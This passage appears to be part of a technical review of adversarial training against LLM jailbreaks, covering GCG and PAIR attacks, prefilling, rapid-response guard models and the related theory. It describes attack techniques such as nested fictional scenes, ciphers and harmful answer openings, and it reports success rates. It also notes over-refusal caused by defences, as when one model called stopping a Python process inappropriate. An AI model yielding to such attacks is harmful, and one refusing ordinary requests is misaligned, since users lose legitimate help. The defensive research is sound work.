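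$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \big|\widetilde{R}-\widetilde{R}_{\text{gen}}\big|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

Here $y$ is a harmful answer, $q$ is the distribution of real prompts for it, and $p$ is the generator's distribution. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same set of prompts. For each answer $y$, turning $p$ into $q$ means moving a fraction TV of the probability between prompts, and each unit moved can change the average loss by at most $2M$. Averaging over the answers proves the bound.

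For attack success, which is 0 or 1, the same argument gives a bound of $\varepsilon$. If 30% of real prompts are in the past tense and the generator never uses it, the distance is at least 0.3, and the success rates on real and generated prompts can differ by 30 points. Under the theorem, coverage therefore depends on how closely the generator's prompts match real ones. Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$ for LLaDA-8B, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since nobody has the distribution of real harmful prompts.

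The training also departs from the theorem's assumption of a bounded loss, because its loss contains the logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, which has no lower limit. Hu and colleagues note that clipping would bound the loss, but they had removed the existing loss thresholds because the models became more robust without them. One can still apply the theorem to attack success, although training minimizes a different quantity.

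The filter is a bigger departure because it keeps only the best 16 of every 1,000 prompts, or 1.6% of the generator's output. If the scores have no ties, the distance between the kept prompts and the full output is about 0.984, so even for a perfect generator the bound would guarantee almost nothing about the prompts used in training. Training on the hardest prompts is still sensible, since a model that withstands them will probably withstand easier ones, but that argument is separate from the bound and no theorem supports it.

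Finally, the bound has no term for the error from using only 100 answers with 16 prompts each. For a model fixed in advance, the missing term is easy to estimate. Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of a harmful answer to a random prompt, and the other half a 50% chance. The measured average then has the following standard deviation:

| Requests | Prompts per request | Standard deviation |
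|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 16 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.0 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1.1 points |

In this example, going beyond 16 prompts per request for the same 100 requests barely reduces the error, while spreading 1,600 prompts over 1,600 requests halves it. A trained model's true error will be larger because the model can adapt to its training prompts, but the number of requests still limits how much additional prompts can help.

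### More distinct requests

A controlled version of this comparison would fix the number of updates and the total number of prompts at 1,600, and train on, say, 25, 100 or 400 requests, with 64, 16 or 4 prompts per request. None of these studies does this for adversarial training.

The closest study is Guan, Chen and Pan's *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, by direct preference optimization, which teaches the model to prefer the safe answer in each pair of answers to the same request. Training used between 100 and 63,094 pairs and included no attacks. The test combined requests from another benchmark with an attack that discourages refusals. Attack success fell steadily as the training set grew.

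The amount of training grew along with the data, so this curve doesn't isolate the effect of data on robustness. Every run made two passes through its pairs in batches of 256, which gives one or two weight updates with 100 pairs and almost 500 with all 63,094. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets got more optimization steps. One or two updates hardly change a model, whatever the data, so the low end of the curve is weak evidence of how many requests are enough. They also count pairs, and there may be fewer distinct requests than pairs.

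Another of their results doesn't have this problem. Pairs with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer worked better than the unfiltered data. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that 16 ineffective prompts per request did worse than a single effective one.

They also trained models on a single area of harm, with 787 pairs about cybercrime or 1,500 about physical harm or toxicity. On average over three models, this lowered attack success on harmful requests in general. Refusal therefore carried over to kinds of request not covered by this training, although all three models had already had refusal training, and the new training may only have reinforced it. The general version of the training raised over-refusal from 20.5% to 27.7%.

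## 2024 to 2026: kinds of attack not seen in training

A model that resists the attacks it was trained on can still fail against a new one. If it has seen too few examples, its resistance is patchy, and more examples of the same attacks should improve it. But more examples may make no difference if the new attack produces prompts that the old ones never would.

Let $\hat R_P$ be the attack success rate on the training prompts, $R_P$ the rate on new prompts from the same attacks, and $R_Q$ the rate on prompts from a new attack. Then

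$$R_Q = \hat R_P + (R_P - \hat R_P) + (R_Q - R_P).$$

The first bracket is the shortage of examples, and the second is the change of distribution. The clearest example of a change of distribution is R2D2, the model trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it 5.5% of the time, and PAIR succeeded 48.0% of the time. Even if training on more GCG prompts had reduced GCG's success rate to zero, PAIR's would have stayed at 48.0% unless the extra training also helped against rewording.

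The case for a shortage depends on how much new attacks have in common with old ones, and some have a lot in common.

### Short suffixes in training, long ones in the attack

A new attack may differ from those used in training only in length. Longer GCG suffixes are more effective but take longer to find, so training on them takes more compute. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* offers a theory of how well training on short suffixes protects against long ones.

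The theory replaces the chat model with a one-layer transformer that has no softmax, and replaces refusal with linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples, each pairing a vector of $d$ coordinates with a number, and a final vector whose number the model must predict. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift each of their vectors by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$ and the suffixes are not much longer than the prompt, the robust risk is at most of order

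$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4 .$$

When the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps the last term the same.

The theorem behind this formula has explicit constants, so we can calculate a specific case. Suppose each prompt has 100 examples, each with 20 independent coordinates of variance 1, and $\epsilon = \sqrt{20}$. The last column gives the model's average answer on an unmodified prompt, as a fraction of the correct answer.

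| Training suffix | Attack suffix | Bound on robust risk | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 195 | 47% |
| 5 | 100 | 951 | 47% |
| 10 | 100 | 240 | 22% |
| 20 | 100 | 67 | 8% |

Lengthening the attack from 25 to 100 examples raises the bound from 195 to 951, and doubling the training suffix lowers it to 240, roughly as the formula predicts. But the bound stays above 40 here whatever the suffix lengths, and a model that always answers zero has a robust risk of only 10, so the bound can't show that the trained model is any better than that. Training on longer suffixes protects the model by shrinking every answer towards zero (last column), which leaves the attacker less to distort, much as a chat model becomes harder to attack by refusing more of everything.

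The setting also leaves out most of what makes new attacks hard to defend against. The training and test attacks are of the same kind, and the bound covers only one mild change of distribution. Nothing in the model corresponds to rewording a request or judging whether it is harmful. Training minimizes the average loss over all possible regression tasks rather than over a finite training set, so there is no shortage of examples.

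The experiments on language models are more informative, covering five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, trained against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On all five models, GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30%, even against 120-token suffixes. For BEAST and GCQ, two suffix attacks not used in training, the correlation was clear on only some models. Each correlation uses 48 points, but these come from only six trained versions of a model, so the reported significance is overstated.

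Two other attacks, PAIR and DeepInception, add no suffix. DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional scenes. The table gives each attack's success rate (%) on 100 requests, by the length of the training suffix.

| Attack | Model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 55 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
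| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the shortest suffixes helped a great deal against PAIR, and longer ones added nothing beyond chance variation, which is about 5 points at these rates. Lengthening a suffix makes the attack stronger but doesn't add an example, so this isn't a direct test of whether more data would help. Still, it suggests that some PAIR attacks would succeed however strong the GCG training was. This wasn't true of DeepInception, although it looks no more like a GCG suffix than PAIR does. An attack's absence from training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work.

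### Perturbed embeddings and real words

Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, but users can send only tokens, so every real attack is of a kind not seen in training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* examines why the training still helps.

The analysis uses the same regression problem and adds a matrix that maps each input vector to an embedding. Training perturbs the embeddings, while the test attack shifts the original vectors. The bound on robust risk shrinks as the perturbation radius used in training grows. It also depends on the matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions.

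If the attacker can shift an input by a distance of 1, and the matrix triples lengths in one direction and halves them in another, the attack can move the embedding by 3 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second. Training with a radius of 2 covers the second shift but not the first, so very large singular values leave some attacks uncovered. According to the bound, very small ones are also harmful, presumably because the embedding then loses information the model needs. The paper proposes a penalty on the variance of the singular values and reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models against six attacks.

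This suggests that for protection to carry over from one kind of attack to another, the changes allowed in training should include the new attack's effect on the model, or come close to it. Replacing one token with another moves one embedding, which a large enough radius might cover. But rewriting a request in the past tense can change the number and order of the tokens, which a small shift to each original embedding can't reproduce. The regression theory therefore gives no reason to expect protection against rewording.

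### Attacks as combinations of known skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that new attacks mostly reuse old tricks, using 32 attack papers published over two years. If the hypothesis holds, a developer could prepare for new attacks by collecting the old tricks. An automated pipeline extracted the skills used in each attack, such as giving the model a fictional role or writing a sensitive word in code, and compressed them into a dictionary of basic skills. The paper found that combinations of a few earlier skills describe unseen attacks well, and that the descriptions improve steadily as the dictionary covers more skills.

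The steady improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of it is automatic, because adding entries to a dictionary can't make the best description of an attack worse. Researchers also borrow from each other's papers, so their attacks may have more in common than attacks by people who don't publish.

The training results are more convincing. Dabas and colleagues' method, ASCoT, trains a model on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks. It made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, and kept over-refusal low. The researchers conclude that covering more skills matters and that adding data alone is not enough.

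A calculation shows why the two could differ so much. Suppose there are 50 skills and every attack combines three of them at random. If the training attacks cover 25 skills, only 12% of new attacks use familiar skills alone. Another million training prompts that use the same 25 skills wouldn't change that share, but covering 40 skills would raise it to 50%, and covering 45 would raise it to 72%. Under this hypothesis, the failure is both a shortage of data and a change of distribution, because the training data covers too few skills, however many prompts it has for each. Even covering every skill might not prevent the failure, because 50 skills form 19,600 combinations of three and the model will have trained on few of them.

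Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, vary the attacks on the model's activations instead of varying the prompts. Earlier latent adversarial training mostly searched for one perturbation of the activations that either produced a fixed harmful answer or switched refusal off, and then trained the model to refuse despite it. Chen and colleagues argue that this exposes the model to too few ways of failing.

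Their method learns several perturbations of an early layer at once. It records the average shift each one causes in a later layer, makes these shifts the columns of a matrix, and maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With two shifts of length 3, the nuclear norm is 6 if they are at right angles and about 4.2 if they are identical, so the search favours shifts that are large and different. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under every perturbation and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

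On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the perturbations produced more varied harmful answers than earlier methods, and training against them improved resistance to jailbreaks without excessive over-refusal. The tests included GCG, TAP, translated requests and requests wrapped in computer code. The training used plain harmful requests and no jailbreak prompts, so all of these attacks were new to the models. The gain is hard to attribute to variety alone, because the nuclear norm also rewards large shifts and the new perturbations may simply have been stronger than the old ones.

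### Thirty training prompts

Variety in the training attacks seems to matter much less in the experiments in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and learns to strengthen or weaken each head's output depending on the prompt. The smaller of the two training sets has only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

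They tested the defence on 2,115 new harmful prompts for each of five models. The prompts were of nine kinds, one of which was a plain harmful request with no attack. The table gives the share of prompts that the models rejected, averaged over kinds and models.

| Harmful training prompts | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG | 96.58% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% |
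| GCG only | 97.18% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% |

Training on plain requests did as well as training on three kinds of prompt, even though it included no jailbreak attacks. One reason is that the models already rejected about 71% of the test prompts without the defence, which trained them on refusals of a kind they already gave. Fifteen examples may be enough to make an existing refusal more likely, though they wouldn't be enough to teach a model what a harmful request is. Obidov and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on prompts that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG, so attacks were used in developing the defence.

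The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for the shortage view. When training used 120 prompts instead of 30, from the same three kinds, the rejection rate rose from 96.58% to 99.05%. The improvement extended to attacks not included in training. On OpenChat-3.5, for example, the rejection rate for PAIR rose from 82% to 92%.

All these results come from test prompts that don't depend on the defence. Obidov and colleagues also tested two attacks that adapt to the defended model: GCG, which searches for suffixes directly against it, and PAIR, which rewrites requests in response to its answers. The table gives attack success averaged over the five models, with the defence trained on plain requests.

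| Attack | No defence | Defence, fixed prompts | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

The two adaptive attacks succeeded two and a half to three times as often as fixed prompts. On DeepSeek-7B, each succeeded about 28% of the time. The defence still helped, and its average rejection rate was 85.23%, compared with 79.45% and 65.70% for the two other defences. But both adaptive attacks are standard algorithms aimed at a new model, and an attack designed around the scaled heads might succeed more often.

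The adaptive tests covered only the version trained on plain requests, so they don't show whether training on several kinds of attack would have made the model harder to break. The near-tie between 96.44% and 96.58% was measured on fixed prompts. Training on varied attacks may matter more when the attacker can search for whatever the training missed.

### One example of each new attack

A developer could also wait for new attacks to appear and respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a guard model screens each request before it reaches the chat model. When the developer notices a successful jailbreak, a language model writes imitations that use the same technique for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each kind of attack. The developer then trains the guard on the imitations together with ordinary prompts.

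With one observed example of each of six attacks, this method reduced attack success by 99.6% on average across three chat models. Against altered versions of the attacks, the reduction was 93.6%. For example, one attack writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and its altered version uses Morse code. An attack that had succeeded half the time would then succeed 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% for the altered version. The guard's refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

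This is strong evidence that the guard's earlier training had lacked particular kinds of attack. That training had not stopped these attacks, but training on one prompt of the right kind and imitations of it stopped nearly all of them. Generating more imitations per observed example also greatly improved the defence. The imitations add little information about the attack itself, so their benefit resembles that of generated images on CIFAR-10.

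A quick fix can depend on an attack's surface form. In a simpler defence, Peng and colleagues had a language model write text patterns that matched the observed attack, and blocked any prompt that fitted them. After one example, this defence worked well on new prompts from the same attacks, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the trained guard did.

The altered versions stand in for attackers who adapt, but Peng and colleagues chose them in advance. An attacker who searches against the updated guard would probably do better, as GCG and PAIR did against the defence of Obidov and colleagues. In addition, all the harmful requests came from AdvBench, whose near-duplicates probably fall on both sides of the split. The good results on new requests are therefore weaker evidence than the results on altered attacks.

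Rapid response also does not protect against the first use of an attack. The amount of harm depends on how soon the developer notices the attack, and for some kinds of misuse a single success could be enough to cause serious harm.

### Answers that have already begun

All these defences concern the prompt, but a model can also fail partway through its answer. A language model writes each token based on those before it. Refusal training usually uses examples that refuse from the first word. If an attack makes the model start with "Sure, here is", it has to continue from an opening that those examples never contained. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, distinguish refusing from the start from switching to a refusal after a harmful opening.

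Their first proposition shows that training can leave undetermined whether a model recovers after starting a harmful answer. If the loss depends only on what a model does at each step of a fixed refusal, two models can have the same loss even though one always refuses after a certain harmful opening and the other never does. Under the training attack, their refusal rates differ by at most the probability of that opening, so if it begins one answer in 1,000, an ordinary test would find a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points. But an attacker who starts the model's answer with that opening, a technique called prefilling, would always get a refusal from one model and never from the other.

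The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening is independent of its behaviour after any other. Real networks use the same weights after every opening, so learning to refuse from the start may also help them recover. The proposition therefore identifies behaviour that the loss doesn't control, but it doesn't show that trained models fail in this way.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this on the Qwen2.5-14B model that Hu and colleagues had trained on generated prompts, prefilling its answers with the beginnings of harmful ones. Without a prefill, the model almost always refused. After eight prefilled tokens, it no longer refused directly, but it rarely gave a harmful answer. Most often it failed to recover, and either stopped or produced broken text.

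Their own method trains the model on the openings it produces under attack. The model answers an attacked prompt, while a frozen copy is given the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse. At each position in the harmful answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's. The copy often favours switching to a refusal, so the model learns to refuse partway through an answer. After the same eight-token prefill, a model trained this way still refused in a substantial share of cases.

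The new method also does better against ordinary jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of 100 JailbreakBench requests on which at least one attack succeeded, the percentage on which PAIR succeeded, and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Training | Any attack | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100 | 92 | 84.0 |
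| | Hu and colleagues | 44 | 35 | 50.0 |
| | Self-distillation | 14 | 3 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100 | 70 | 80.0 |
| | Hu and colleagues | 47 | 38 | 42.4 |
| | Self-distillation | 8 | 0 | 44.0 |

Most of the improvement is against PAIR, which was used in training for self-distillation but not for the models of Hu and colleagues, so the comparison is uneven as a test of new attacks. The prefill results are better evidence for self-distillation, because its training attacks did not supply the start of the answer.

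The PAIR column also shows that results depend on the version of the attack. Hu and colleagues reported a 0% success rate for PAIR against their Qwen2.5-14B model, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 35% against the released model on the same benchmark. Differences in the judge could explain part of the gap, but PAIR's success rate also depends on its implementation and the number of attempts. A low success rate for a new attack is therefore convincing only if the attack was implemented well and allowed enough attempts.

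Self-distillation made over-refusal worse on Qwen2.5-14B, which refused 64% of harmless prompts that use figurative language, up from 4% before training. When asked how to stop a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. Some of its resistance to attacks may come from refusing more often in general. On Llama-3-8B, models trained with the two methods answered about the same share of harmless prompts, so over-refusal can't explain why self-distillation did better there.
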